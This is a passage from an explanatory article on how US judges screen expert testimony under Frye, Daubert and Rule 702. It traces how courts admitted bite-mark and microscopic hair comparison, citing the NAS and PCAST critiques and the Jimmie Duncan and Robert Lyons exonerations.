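# Judicial gatekeeping of expert testimony and the forensic science failures it missed

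## The rules for admitting experts and the report that tested them

Judicial gatekeeping is a judge's decision, before a jury hears an expert witness, about whether the expert's testimony is reliable enough to admit. In the United States, trial judges have this duty in both civil and criminal cases, and the testimony can be about anything from the cause of a cancer to the gun that fired a bullet. Few judges have scientific training. Over the past century, courts and rule-makers have written several tests to guide them, but judges applying those tests admitted bite-mark comparison, microscopic hair comparison and other forensic methods that scientific reviewers later found to lack support.

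The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all, and the jury decides its weight, meaning how much it should count. A judge who doubts an expert's testimony can exclude it, or admit it and trust the jury to discount it. Many judges have preferred to admit it.

### Why experts may give opinions

An ordinary witness testifies to what he or she saw or heard, but an expert may offer an opinion, even about events the expert never witnessed. The committee notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) follow a Tennessee court in saying that ordinary witnesses reason as people do in everyday life, while experts reason in a way that only specialists can master. For example, an ordinary witness with the relevant experience can tell the jury that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert can explain that bruising around the eyes points to a skull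 injury.

The law gives experts this freedom on the assumption that their opinions rest on a reliable body of knowledge. Somebody has to check that assumption, and jurors are badly placed to do it because they lack the knowledge the expert is there to supply. They also tend to trust forensic science from the start. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, put three false statements to 322 Americans eligible for jury service. One was that a century of scientific tests had shown everyone's fingerprints to be unique; another was that good data exist on the accuracy of most forensic methods that courts admit. More than four in five people believed each statement, and 64 percent believed all three. The respondents hadn't heard a cross-examination, so the survey doesn't show what a jury would conclude after a well-argued trial. But a defense lawyer who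 wants to challenge a forensic examiner has to overcome some initial trust.

### Frye and general acceptance

The oldest American test for admitting expert testimony comes from a murder case. In November 1920, someone shot Dr. R. W. Brown at his home in Washington. James Frye confessed the following year, then took it back. His lawyers turned to William Marston, a psychologist who had devised a lie-detection test based on systolic blood pressure. Marston tested Frye in jail and declared him truthful. By one account retold in *Frye's Backstory* (2014), the trial judge spent five minutes with Marston's dissertation and papers before refusing to let him testify. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

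In *Frye v. United States* (1923), Frye's lawyers appealed only the exclusion of Marston's deception test, and lost. The test assumed that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. In an opinion of about two pages, the D.C. Circuit wrote that a scientific principle passes from an experimental stage to a demonstrable one somewhere in a "twilight zone". Before a court admits testimony deduced from the principle, the principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." The court found that physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept Marston's test.

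Under the Frye test, a judge needs to know only what the specialists think and does not have to understand the science. This worked well in Frye's own case. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, a pioneer of police lie detection, wrote to Marston about people in his files who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure.

It is hard to decide whose acceptance counts. The court in Frye looked to physiologists and psychologists, most of whom had no stake in Marston's device. It might well have gotten a different answer if it had asked only people who gave lie-detector tests for a living. A judge likewise learns very little by asking bite-mark examiners whether their field generally accepts bite-mark comparison.

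### Daubert and the five factors

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialized knowledge would assist the jury, and it did not mention general acceptance. Lawyers argued for 18 years over whether the Frye test had survived, until the Supreme Court settled the matter for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993).

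The plaintiffs in Daubert claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when mothers took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a reanalysis of earlier studies of human populations. The trial judge excluded them because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation. As the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the handbook written for federal judges, tells it, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the sole test. In its place the majority told trial judges to assess reliability themselves, and offered five factors to consider:

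1. whether anyone has tested the technique or theory, or could test it;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

No factor is decisive, and the list is open-ended. Testing usually matters most because the Court saw science as forming hypotheses and trying to prove them false. Publication matters because it lets other scientists look for flaws, though a sound new idea may not have been published yet.

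Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this part of the decision gave judges the obligation or the authority to become "amateur scientists". That is a fair description of the job. Judges applying Frye could mostly rely on whether experts in the field accepted a method, but Daubert requires them to assess whether its error rate is acceptable and whether the study that measured it was sound.

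When the Bendectin case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the judges applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again. The experts had done their research for the lawsuit, no journal had reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The judges wrote that they had been given only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability."

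The Ninth Circuit gave great weight to whether scientists had done their research independently of any lawsuit. In a footnote, however, it conceded that this matters little for disciplines used mainly in court. That exception covers much of forensic science. Few people outside the justice system have any reason to compare bite marks, for example, so a judge can't evaluate the method by its record in ordinary commercial or scientific use.

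Some of the Court's language was also confusing. It told judges to admit expert testimony only if it was more likely than not reliable, but it also called cross-examination and contrary evidence the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence." The National Academies point out that those means are appropriate once a judge has found the testimony admissible. Some judges took the Court's statement to mean that they should admit shaky testimony and let the jury decide whether to believe it.

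### Joiner and Kumho Tire

Two later cases developed these rules. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, often had to put his hands into transformer fluid. The city later found PCBs, a group of hazardous industrial chemicals, in some of its transformers. Joiner developed lung cancer, and his experts were ready to testify that PCBs had promoted it. They cited experiments in which infant mice injected with massive doses had developed a different type of tumor. They also cited four studies of exposed people. In one, the researchers had declined to link workers' lung-cancer deaths to their factory. Another concerned a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.

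In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the trial judge excluded the experts, an appeals court reversed, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and that an expert's word alone cannot close the gap. It also held that appeals courts must review these rulings only for abuse of discretion, which means they must let a ruling they disagree with stand unless it was clearly unreasonable or rested on a legal mistake.

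Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with part of the ruling. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, whereas the trial judge had rejected them one at a time. Under Daubert, judges were supposed to examine an expert's method and leave the conclusions to the jury, and Stevens thought the trial judge had rejected the conclusions instead. The majority answered that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct from one another," meaning that a big enough leap from the data to the conclusion counts as a defect of method.

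Stevens also noted that the Court had not held that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. This matters in criminal cases because appellate courts defer to a trial judge's decision to admit a weak expert as well as a decision to exclude one. Two judges can therefore reach opposite results on the same method, and both rulings can survive an appeal.

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the majority but conceded that judges lack the scientific training the task requires. He suggested that judges question the experts at pretrial hearings, use specially trained law clerks, and appoint experts of their own.

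Joiner's case concerned scientific testimony, which left open whether experts could avoid scrutiny by claiming experience instead. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) that they could not. A tire had blown out on a minivan and killed a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, looked for four physical signs of misuse and concluded that a tire was defective if he found fewer than two. This tire was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. It showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson dismissed them as insignificant. He claimed to read tiny differences in tread wear, yet he could not say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

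The justices upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony. They held that gatekeeping covers every kind of expert, and that an expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that specialists use in their ordinary work. Judges may put Daubert's questions even to a witness who relies purely on experience, such as a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff. The justices also wrote that general acceptance within a field doesn't show that testimony is reliable when the field itself is unreliable, such as astrology.

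The rules still left judges wide latitude over how to test reliability, including whether to hold a hearing at all. A judge may skip the inquiry in ordinary cases where the method's reliability is "properly taken for granted." Fingerprint and firearms comparison had been used in court for decades by then, so a busy judge could easily have classed them as ordinary.

### Rule 702 today

Rule 702 now lets a witness with expert "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" give an opinion if the side offering the witness shows the judge that four conditions are more likely than not met. The expert's specialized knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact. The testimony must be based on enough facts or data. It must also be "the product of reliable principles and methods", and the opinion must reflect "a reliable application" of those principles and methods to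 the case.

The requirements about data, methods and application date from 2000, when rule-makers wrote the lessons of Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire into the rule. They did not expect judges to exclude experts en masse. In its note that year, the committee observed that judges after Daubert had rejected experts only as "the exception rather than the rule." It also stressed that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge can admit two experts who contradict each other.

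The 2023 amendment put the more-likely-than-not standard into the text of the rule. The standard already applied, but many courts had been treating doubts about an expert's data or application as questions of weight for the jury, and the committee wrote that these courts had misapplied the rule. The amendment also reworded the last requirement, so judges now ask whether the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of the method, rather than whether the expert reliably applied it. The new wording covers experts who do the work properly but overstate the result. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that the rule-makers had considered a separate rule for forensic experts and rejected it. They settled for a note urging judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

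All of this depends on somebody objecting. If the opposing lawyer stays silent, the judge need not make any findings under Rule 702.

State courts, which try most American criminal cases, choose their own test. Most have moved to Daubert or something close to it, and a minority keep Frye. Florida switched to Daubert in May 2019, and Maryland followed within fifteen months, joining what the law firm Crowell & Moring calls a "supermajority" in *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard*. Three of Maryland's judges dissented, arguing that the majority had not studied how the change would affect Black people, other people of color and people of different economic means.

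### Exonerations and the 2009 report

By the mid-2000s, DNA testing had exposed a number of wrongful convictions that rested on embellished or misleading forensic evidence. In each case, the courts' screening had failed. Exonerations seem to show how often that happens. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, records whether false or misleading forensic evidence, among other factors, contributed to each wrongful conviction it lists.

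The share of exonerations with that label is not an error rate, because exonerated prisoners are not a random sample of convicted people, or even of wrongly convicted people. To get onto the list, a prisoner usually needs a sentence long enough to justify years of legal work, someone willing to do it, and new evidence that a court will accept. If that evidence is DNA, the police must have collected and kept biological material.

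Forensic error's share of exonerations can be very different from its share of wrongful convictions. Suppose there are 1,000 wrongful convictions, 100 due to a bad forensic comparison and 900 due to other causes. If testable DNA survives in half of the forensic cases but only a tenth of the others, it will free 50 people from the first group and 90 from the second. Forensic error then appears in 36 percent of the exonerations, though it caused 10 percent of the wrongful convictions. If DNA survived less often in the forensic cases than in the others, the bias would run the other way. Calculating how often a method fails requires testing it, because a list of exonerations leaves out all the cases in which the examiner was right.

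In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The error extended doubts about forensic science to fingerprinting, which most people thought infallible. Congress asked the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, for a review. Work began in 2006, and *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* came out in 2009.

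The committee's main finding, as the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) summarizes it, was that apart from nuclear DNA analysis no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link a trace to one specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Its specific complaints were these:

- Examiners relied on personal judgment, and different examiners could reach different answers from the same evidence.
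- Few studies had measured how often those judgments were right.
- Researchers had not established how common most features are. If a pattern on a shoe sole matches, a jury needs to know how many other shoes have it.
- Laboratories did little to shield examiners from information that could bias them, such as a suspect's confession.
- Examiners had no way to learn of their own mistakes.
- Examiners could not attach a measured error rate to their conclusions.

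The committee was hard on judges too, calling the courts "utterly ineffective" at making forensic scientists test their claims.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the field's main professional society, supported the recommendations, but prosecutors were less happy with them. One told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the report was an "agenda-driven attack upon well-founded investigative techniques." Senator Jeff Sessions objected to casting doubt on principles that investigators had used for decades. I think this objection gets the burden of proof backwards. Decades of use would be good evidence if examiners regularly found out when they were wrong, but according to the report, they didn't.

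### Black-box studies and the PCAST report

In 2015 President Obama asked his science advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), what more science could do to strengthen forensic evidence. Their 2016 report examined feature-comparison methods, which compare marks, prints, hairs or bullets to judge whether they share a source. It split the question of reliability into two parts.

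Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to give accurate and repeatable answers under the conditions of its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner carried out the method properly in the case at hand. For example, studies might show that trained examiners do well on clear fingerprints, but a well-qualified examiner might declare a match from a smudged fragment far worse than any print in the studies. The testimony wouldn't be reliable, despite the method's foundational validity and the examiner's qualifications, because nobody knows how well the method works on prints that bad.

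PCAST concluded that black-box studies are the only way to establish the foundational validity of a method that depends mostly on an examiner's judgment. An outsider can inspect a machine's parts and check each step, but can't do the same with an examiner who looks through a microscope and sees enough similarity to declare a match. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, record the answers and count the mistakes, without trying to follow the examiners' reasoning.

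PCAST set conditions for a good study. It must use enough samples, and they must resemble real casework. The examiners must not know the right answers, and nobody may change the protocol partway through. More than one study is needed, because a second team has to be able to reproduce the result. Experts must not claim more accuracy than the studies support. If a method produces false matches one time in 50, no examiner should imply a better record. By these standards, fingerprint comparison was the only method other than DNA analysis that passed, and it passed with caveats. Bite marks, footwear, firearms marks and microscopic hair comparison all failed.

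Replies came quickly, and most were hostile. The National District Attorneys Association called the report "scientifically irresponsible", and both it and the FBI said PCAST had ignored published studies validating the methods. Crime laboratory directors called PCAST's definition of a proper study "arbitrary". A regional association of forensic scientists argued that examiners' daily experience was itself a measure of reliability.

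The district attorneys also argued that feature comparison is partly technical skill, so courts shouldn't hold it to scientific standards of validity. Kumho Tire answers part of this argument by requiring technical experts to be reliable too, but the Supreme Court has never spelled out how a judge should test a technical method that isn't science. PCAST replied in a January 2017 addendum that none of its critics had named an alternative to testing that could show a subjective method to be valid. I find that hard to rebut, because a second examiner who checks the first one's work shows only that two people agree, and they can agree on the wrong answer.

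Ted Hunt made a narrower and stronger objection in 2018. He accepted that examiners' methods need empirical testing but thought PCAST had defined an acceptable test too tightly. The Justice Department took a similar position in a January 2021 statement. The dispute over firearms evidence is largely about which studies should count and how to score "inconclusive" answers, and reasonable people can disagree about both.

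### The bodies that followed

The 2009 report also led to new institutions. In 2013 the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set up the National Commission on Forensic Science. Its 37 members included examiners, academic scientists, judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers. Between 2014 and 2017 they adopted 20 recommendations and 23 statements of views, including one that examiners should see only the information their task requires. The commission's charter expired in April 2017, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who had defended the old methods in the Senate, did not renew it.

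NIST created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees in 2014 to develop technical standards for forensic work. It outlived the commission, and its several hundred members were still working in late 2024. They keep a registry of standards they consider sound. In 2020 three of the organization's scientists complained that some of these were "vacuous" because they required a laboratory to have a procedure without specifying what a good one would be. Members of the board that wrote the standards replied that the standards were an improvement and that later versions could fix the gaps. The dispute matters in court because the existence of standards is one of Daubert's five factors, and a prosecutor can cite a standard on the registry whether or not it requires a good procedure.

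Neither body could require judges to admit or exclude evidence, and judges could rely on earlier court rulings. The National Academies caution that many of the decisions judges cite on these methods predate the two reports and may not be consistent with them. Koehler found that trial courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence, often because other courts had admitted it before.

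## Bite-mark comparison

Forensic odontologists are dentists who work on legal cases. They identify bodies from dental records. Some also compare bite marks, a separate and much weaker technique in which they examine an injury on someone's skin and give an opinion about whose teeth made it. Giannelli (2018), in *Forensic Science*, wrote that American courts had admitted bite-mark evidence in hundreds of trials, many of them death-penalty cases, and that no reported decision had ever rejected it. The Intercept (2024) reported at least 39 wrongful convictions and indictments supported by bite-mark evidence.

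### How a comparison works

A human bite usually leaves two facing arcs of bruises or scrapes, one from the upper front teeth and one from the lower. The examiner decides whether an injury is a bite at all, then photographs it with a ruler in the frame so the photograph can be printed life-size. Investigators may also swab the skin for saliva, which can contain the biter's DNA.

Next, a dentist takes a mold of the suspect's teeth and makes a plaster cast from it. The examiner traces or scans the biting edges of the cast onto a transparent sheet, called an overlay, and lays it on the photograph. The examiner then compares the width of the arcs, the gaps between teeth and the angle of each tooth, and gives an opinion.

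Bite-mark comparison has no measured threshold for how many teeth must line up or how large a mismatch rules a suspect out. Because skin stretches, even the biter's teeth won't fit the mark exactly. The examiner has to decide whether a mismatch comes from stretched skin or from someone else's teeth, and an examiner who already believes the suspect is guilty can attribute every mismatch to the skin.

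A bite-mark examiner's opinion is useful only if people's front teeth differ enough to tell apart, skin records those differences accurately, and examiners can interpret the marks correctly. Courts admitted the technique before anyone had shown any of this.

### How courts came to admit it

A California appeals court issued the founding American decision on bite-mark comparison, *People v. Marx*, in 1975. Someone had killed an elderly woman and bitten her nose deeply enough for dentists to make a three-dimensional model of the wound. Three dentists matched the bite to Walter Marx. The judges acknowledged that identifying people by their bites was not an established science, which should have been a serious obstacle under the Frye test. They held that Frye did not apply because the dentists had used familiar tools such as X-rays, photographs and models, and the judge or jury could check the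 comparison by looking at the exhibits.

The expert's opinion depends on how many other people's teeth would have looked just as similar and how far the skin moved during the bite. Jurors can see from the exhibits whether two patterns are similar, but they can't judge either of these things. The wound in Marx was also unusually deep and clear. Many later cases involved flat bruises, but lawyers could still cite Marx in them.

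Ted Bundy's 1979 trial in Florida made bite-mark comparison famous. Odontologists including Richard Souviron and Lowell Levine told the jury that Bundy's crooked teeth had made a bite on one of two students murdered in a Tallahassee sorority house. The jury convicted him, and he later confessed to many killings. But the case was a poor test of the method, because one right answer about a man whom other evidence also implicated is almost no guide to how often examiners are wrong.

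Judges then began to rely on each other's rulings. A Wisconsin appeals court upheld bite-mark testimony in Robert Lee Stinson's case in 1986, and Mississippi's Supreme Court declared such testimony admissible in Levon Brooks's case in 1999. DNA evidence later cleared both men, so two of the decisions a judge could cite in favor of the method came from cases where it had helped convict an innocent person.

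Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge whom Giannelli quotes, explained why judges keep relying on precedent. A busy trial judge can cite decades of case law to avoid holding a hearing, and can expect the appeals court to find no abuse of discretion. Each new ruling then adds to the case law. If none of the judges examined any data, a long line of decisions supports the method no better than the first decision did.

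### Are front teeth distinctive?

The argument that everyone's teeth are unique usually relied on multiplication. If each of six front teeth can sit in 100 distinguishable positions, independently of the others, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible arrangements, and two people are very unlikely to share one. Raymond Rawson and colleagues published a calculation of this kind in 1984. Rawson later testified against Stinson and Ray Krone, an Arizona man whom DNA evidence cleared in 2002.

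But teeth are not independent. A narrow jaw crowds all of them at once, and some arrangements are far more common than others. If the positions of two teeth largely fixed the other four, the same calculation would give only 100², or 10,000, arrangements, and a city of a million people would have about 100 people per arrangement. Mary Bush and Peter Bush of the University at Buffalo tested the assumption of independence with David Sheets in a 2011 study of scanned dental casts. They found that tooth positions were correlated and unevenly distributed, and that some people's front teeth matched other people's within the limits of measurement.

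Any two people's teeth would probably differ if measured with a fine enough instrument, and this doesn't prove otherwise. In court, the differences matter only if they are large enough to survive the transfer to skin.

### Does skin record them faithfully?

In 2009, Mary and Peter Bush and their colleagues studied how accurately skin records the shape of teeth. They mounted one set of teeth on a hand-held clamp and used it to make 23 bites in the skin of unembalmed bodies. No two bites had the same measurements, and some were badly distorted.

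A second experiment that year came closer to the question a jury faces. The team sorted 100 dental casts into ten groups by how the teeth were aligned, then used one cast from each group to bite cadavers. When they compared all 100 casts with the resulting marks, they had trouble telling the true biter from others with similar alignment. In some cases another cast fitted the mark better than the one that had made it.

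Some odontologists objected that dead skin does not behave like living skin. They are right that a cadaver doesn't bruise or swell, so the experiments can't give an error rate for real cases. But the differences mostly make real cases harder, because victims struggle, bruises spread and change over several days, and the examiner doesn't know how the body was positioned during the bite. The claim that living skin preserves bite marks more accurately would need experimental evidence.

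### Can examiners read the record?

In 1975, the same year as Marx, the British dental researcher David Whittaker published one of the earliest tests of examiners, in which they matched bites to casts. They were almost always right when the bites were in wax. With bites in pigskin, they were wrong 24 percent of the time under ideal laboratory conditions, and 91 percent of the time when they worked from photographs taken a day later. The study was small, and pigskin isn't human skin. Still, the contrast suggests that the examiners could compare shapes well and that their errors came from the difficulty of reading bites in skin.

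Forty years later, Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty asked a more basic question. They showed photographs of 100 suspected bite marks to odontologists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the field's main certifying body in the United States. For each photograph, the examiners answered three questions:

1. Is there enough evidence to say whether this injury is a human bite?
2. Is it a human bite, not a human bite, or only suggestive of one?
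3. Can you make out distinct arches and individual tooth marks?

The 38 examiners who finished agreed unanimously on the first question in only 4 of the 100 cases, and at least 90 percent of them agreed in only 20. Across all three questions, which come before any attempt to match the injury to a suspect, agreement reached 90 percent in only 8 cases.

Freeman and Pretty didn't know the true cause of every injury, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Agreement still limits how accurate examiners can be as a group. If 60 percent of examiners call a mark a bite and 40 percent say it isn't one, at most 60 percent of them can be right. Some of the disagreement may have come from different levels of caution, since one examiner might call a mark "suggestive" when another would say "yes". Even then, the evidence against a defendant would depend partly on which examiner got the case.

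NIST then reviewed the whole literature. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues published a draft of the review, *Bitemark Analysis*, in October 2022. A two-month comment period brought nine comments (NIST, 2022), and the final version followed in March 2023 with minor changes. The review "found a lack of support for three key premises of the field" (quoted in Forensic Resource Counsel, *Bitemark Analysis*, 2023): the uniqueness of teeth, the accurate transfer of that uniqueness to skin, and examiners' ability to capture and interpret it. This is a weaker finding than a disproof, but the side offering an expert has the burden of showing that the testimony is reliable. A form that NIST hosts on research needs in forensic odontology is marked "No" in the box for ongoing studies that might help, so that support may take a long time to arrive.

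### How far the odontologists retreated

The field's defenders have usually given up the strongest claims and kept the more modest ones. Souviron, one of the Bundy witnesses, and Leslie Haller argued in 2017 that bite-mark analysis should not be confused with matching a mark to a person. Recognizing a bite can alert doctors to child abuse and tell investigators where to swab for DNA. A clear mark might also rule out a suspect, such as one with a wide gap between teeth where the mark shows none. Other defenders have blamed the wrongful convictions on a few reckless practitioners.

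The argument for swabbing bite marks is good, because the identification then rests on DNA. Excluding a suspect based on the mark itself is harder to defend, because the examiner still has to assume that the skin recorded the bite accurately, and the Buffalo experiments cast doubt on that. The field's failures can't be blamed on reckless individuals either, since the examiners who disagreed about Freeman and Pretty's photographs were board-certified and following the board's procedure.

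The board once let its members name a suspect as "the biter". By 2016 its guidelines allowed only three conclusions about a suspect: excluded, not excluded or inconclusive. This was a big retreat, but "not excluded" can still mislead a jury. If half the population's teeth could have made a mark, failing to exclude the defendant means very little, and no examiner knows the true fraction. Also in 2016, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates complaints about forensic work, recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparison until better research existed. PCAST went further, advising the government against spending much money on trying to make the method valid.

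Use of the technique has declined since then, but the National Academies told federal judges in 2025 that lawyers still offer it as evidence and that it will come up in challenges to old convictions for years.

### Jimmie Duncan

One of those challenges came from Louisiana. On December 18, 1993, Jimmie "Chris" Duncan was looking after his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux. Duncan told the police he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and came back to find her face down in the water. According to ProPublica's *He was convicted based on allegedly fabricated bite mark analysis* (2025), child welfare workers and a coroner who examined her body noticed scratches and a faded bruise on her face, but no bite marks. The police arrested Duncan for negligent homicide, which carried at most five years in prison.

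Officials then sent the body to Jackson, Mississippi, where Steven Hayne, a pathologist, and Michael West, a dentist, often worked for prosecutors. Hayne claimed to perform between 1,200 and 1,800 autopsies a year, while the National Association of Medical Examiners recommends no more than 250. He once reported finding a prostate gland in a girl. That night Hayne told a detective that he had found what he believed were bite marks and signs of sexual assault, and the detective asked the district attorney to raise the charge to first-degree murder.

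West examined the body the next morning and filmed the examination. Balko (2026), in *The framing of Chris Duncan*, reports that West pushed and dragged a cast of Duncan's teeth into and across the child's skin more than 50 times. West has described this as "direct comparison", a way of checking the teeth against existing marks. Even on that account, the procedure was indefensible, because a hard cast pressed into skin can leave new marks that nobody can later distinguish from the originals.

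By Duncan's trial in 1998, the American Board of Forensic Odontology had suspended West for a year for overstating his credentials and misidentifying tooth marks. Instead of West, prosecutors called another odontologist, Neal Riesner, who based his opinion on photographs of West's examination. They never showed Riesner the video, and they persuaded the judge to keep it from the jury. The judge found, without explanation, that nothing on it would point to Duncan's innocence. In Marx, the court had justified admitting the comparison on the ground that the fact-finder could check its basis, but Duncan's jurors saw the marks without seeing how they might have been made. They convicted him and sentenced him to death.

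Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer, convicted in two of Hayne and West's other cases, went free in 2008 while Duncan was on death row. Mississippi juries had found each man guilty of murdering a three-year-old girl, but DNA later led to another man, who had killed both girls. Experts concluded that insects and crawfish had made the "bites" on the girl in Brewer's case while feeding on her body in a pond. West conceded in a 2011 deposition that he no longer believed human bite marks were unique or that bite-mark comparison was reliable enough for court.

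The courts were slower. In 2006 Mississippi's Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Eddie Lee Howard, whom West had also matched to a bite mark. The majority wrote that although West had been "wrong a lot," this did not mean, without something more, that he was wrong about Howard. But the prosecution should have had to show that West was right. The court overturned Howard's conviction in 2021, after testing found another man's DNA on the murder weapon.

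Duncan's new lawyers showed the video at a hearing in September 2024. Levine, the Bundy witness, now testifying for the defense, called it "a fraud, simply put." Prosecutors answered that West had only been doing his job, that experts had reached no consensus on whether bite-mark analysis was junk science, and that they did not need the bite-mark evidence. Judge Alvin Sharp vacated the conviction in April 2025, and Duncan left prison on bail that November.

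On June 29, 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Sharp's decision. Finn reports in *La. Supreme Court overturns conviction of man* that the justices noted expert evidence that only West was known to use the pressing method, and that the method had destroyed evidence and "created marks" on the child's skin. Chief Justice John Weimer compared bite-mark analysis to throwing accused witches into lakes to see if they floated. Webster (2026), in *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*, counts Duncan as the tenth prisoner to go free after a conviction that relied partly on West and Hayne.

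The ruling also rested on evidence other than the bite marks. Other experts had disputed Hayne's findings of sexual assault and forcible drowning, and a jailhouse informant had withdrawn his account of a confession. The district attorney, Steve Tew, still maintains that Duncan is guilty. Tew told the justices that the state could place Duncan alone with the child without the bite marks, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court’s Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding*. But Duncan never denied being in the apartment, and his presence is as consistent with an accident as with a murder. The state used the forensic evidence mainly to show that somebody had attacked the child. Tew has until June 2027 to decide on a retrial, according to *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, 2026).

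### Robert Lyons

An Oregon law that took effect in April 2026 lists bite-mark analysis among discredited forensic disciplines, which takes part of the decision about its reliability away from individual judges. On June 16, a court used the law to vacate Robert Lyons's conviction for the 1989 murder of Lori Stabenow in a Eugene motel, as Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Man found guilty of 1989 Eugene motel murder has conviction vacated* (2026) reports. Jurors at his 1990 trial had heard that marks on her body matched his teeth. Lyons left custody on bond on July 17. *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026) reports that he was the first person to have a conviction vacated under the law.

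The decision does not establish that Lyons is innocent. The district attorney told Lookout Eugene-Springfield that DNA evidence from the original trial is still valid, and ordered more testing (*DA says more DNA testing to be done*, 2026). In October, Lyons's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case because evidence had been destroyed, while the detective who led the investigation remained convinced that Lyons was guilty (Adame, *Former detective disputes allegation of ‘investigative misconduct’ in bite-mark evidence murder case*, 2026). In a similar dispute that month, Alabama prosecutors resisted a judge's decision to vacate Charles McCrory's 1985 conviction (Segura and Smith, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder*, 2026).

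### What a judge could have noticed

Most of the judges who admitted bite-mark evidence had no good data on its accuracy. Under Daubert, which Louisiana's courts had adopted five years before Duncan's trial, the lack of data was itself a reason for doubt. Error rate is one of Daubert's five factors, and a judge needs no training in dentistry to notice that an expert can't say how often examiners are wrong. Asked about his own error rate, West put it at "something less than my savior, Jesus Christ." A witness who claims to be nearly infallible but can't point to any test has probably never had a way to discover his mistakes.

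Judges who cited Marx could also have asked whether it applied to the bite mark before them. The wound in Marx was deep and three-dimensional, and the experts in that case considered it exceptional, whereas a judge in a later case might be looking at a photograph of a faint bruise.

Sometimes the experts contradicted each other. At Brewer's trial, Souviron testified for the defense that insects had made the marks West attributed to human teeth. Judges often leave such disagreements for the jury to weigh, which is right when two experts draw different conclusions from a sound method. Here two certified specialists couldn't agree on whether a person had bitten the victim at all, which is a reason to doubt the method.

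In Duncan's case, a judge could have noticed the warning signs in the timeline without knowing anything about dentistry. People who examined the child at the hospital had seen no bites, and the marks were first reported only after the body reached Hayne and West. The prosecution then replaced the dentist who had examined her and fought to keep the film of his work out of court.

A judge who still wasn't sure could have asked the examiner to say which of ten unlabeled dental casts, one of them the suspect's, matched the bite mark. An examiner who was only guessing would pick the suspect's cast one time in ten, so a correct choice would not prove much. But if the examiner picked someone else's cast or could not choose, the judge would have learned that the claimed match was weak evidence before the jury heard about it.

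## Microscopic hair comparison and the audit of old testimony

Microscopic hair comparison has a better foundation than bite-mark comparison. Hair doesn't bruise or stretch as skin does, and hairs from two people often look different under a microscope, so an examiner can sometimes rule a suspect out. A match is much harder to interpret because its value depends on how many other people have similar hair. Nobody knows that number, but FBI examiners testified for decades as if they did.

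### What the examiner compares

The examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with a sample of the suspect's hair, often about 50 hairs from one part of the body. Color and curl are visible to the naked eye. Under the microscope, the examiner looks at the thickness and shape of the shaft, the pigment, the scaly outer layer and the core. The comparison covers more than 20 features in all. The root can also help show whether someone pulled the hair out or it fell out naturally.

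The sample has to be large because the hairs on one person's head differ from each other. Ideally, one of them shares every feature with the crime-scene hair. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that often none does. The examiner may then rely on the range of features across the whole sample. Using the range makes it easier to match a hair to its true source, but also to the wrong person.

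According to the Department of Justice, an examiner can reach one of three conclusions: inclusion, exclusion or inconclusive. An inclusion means only that the suspect belongs to the group of people who could have left the hair. In 1976 Barry Gaudette, a prominent hair researcher, wrote that courts did not know whether the chance of another source was "one in two or one in a billion." The field also had no uniform rule for how many features had to agree before an examiner could declare a match.

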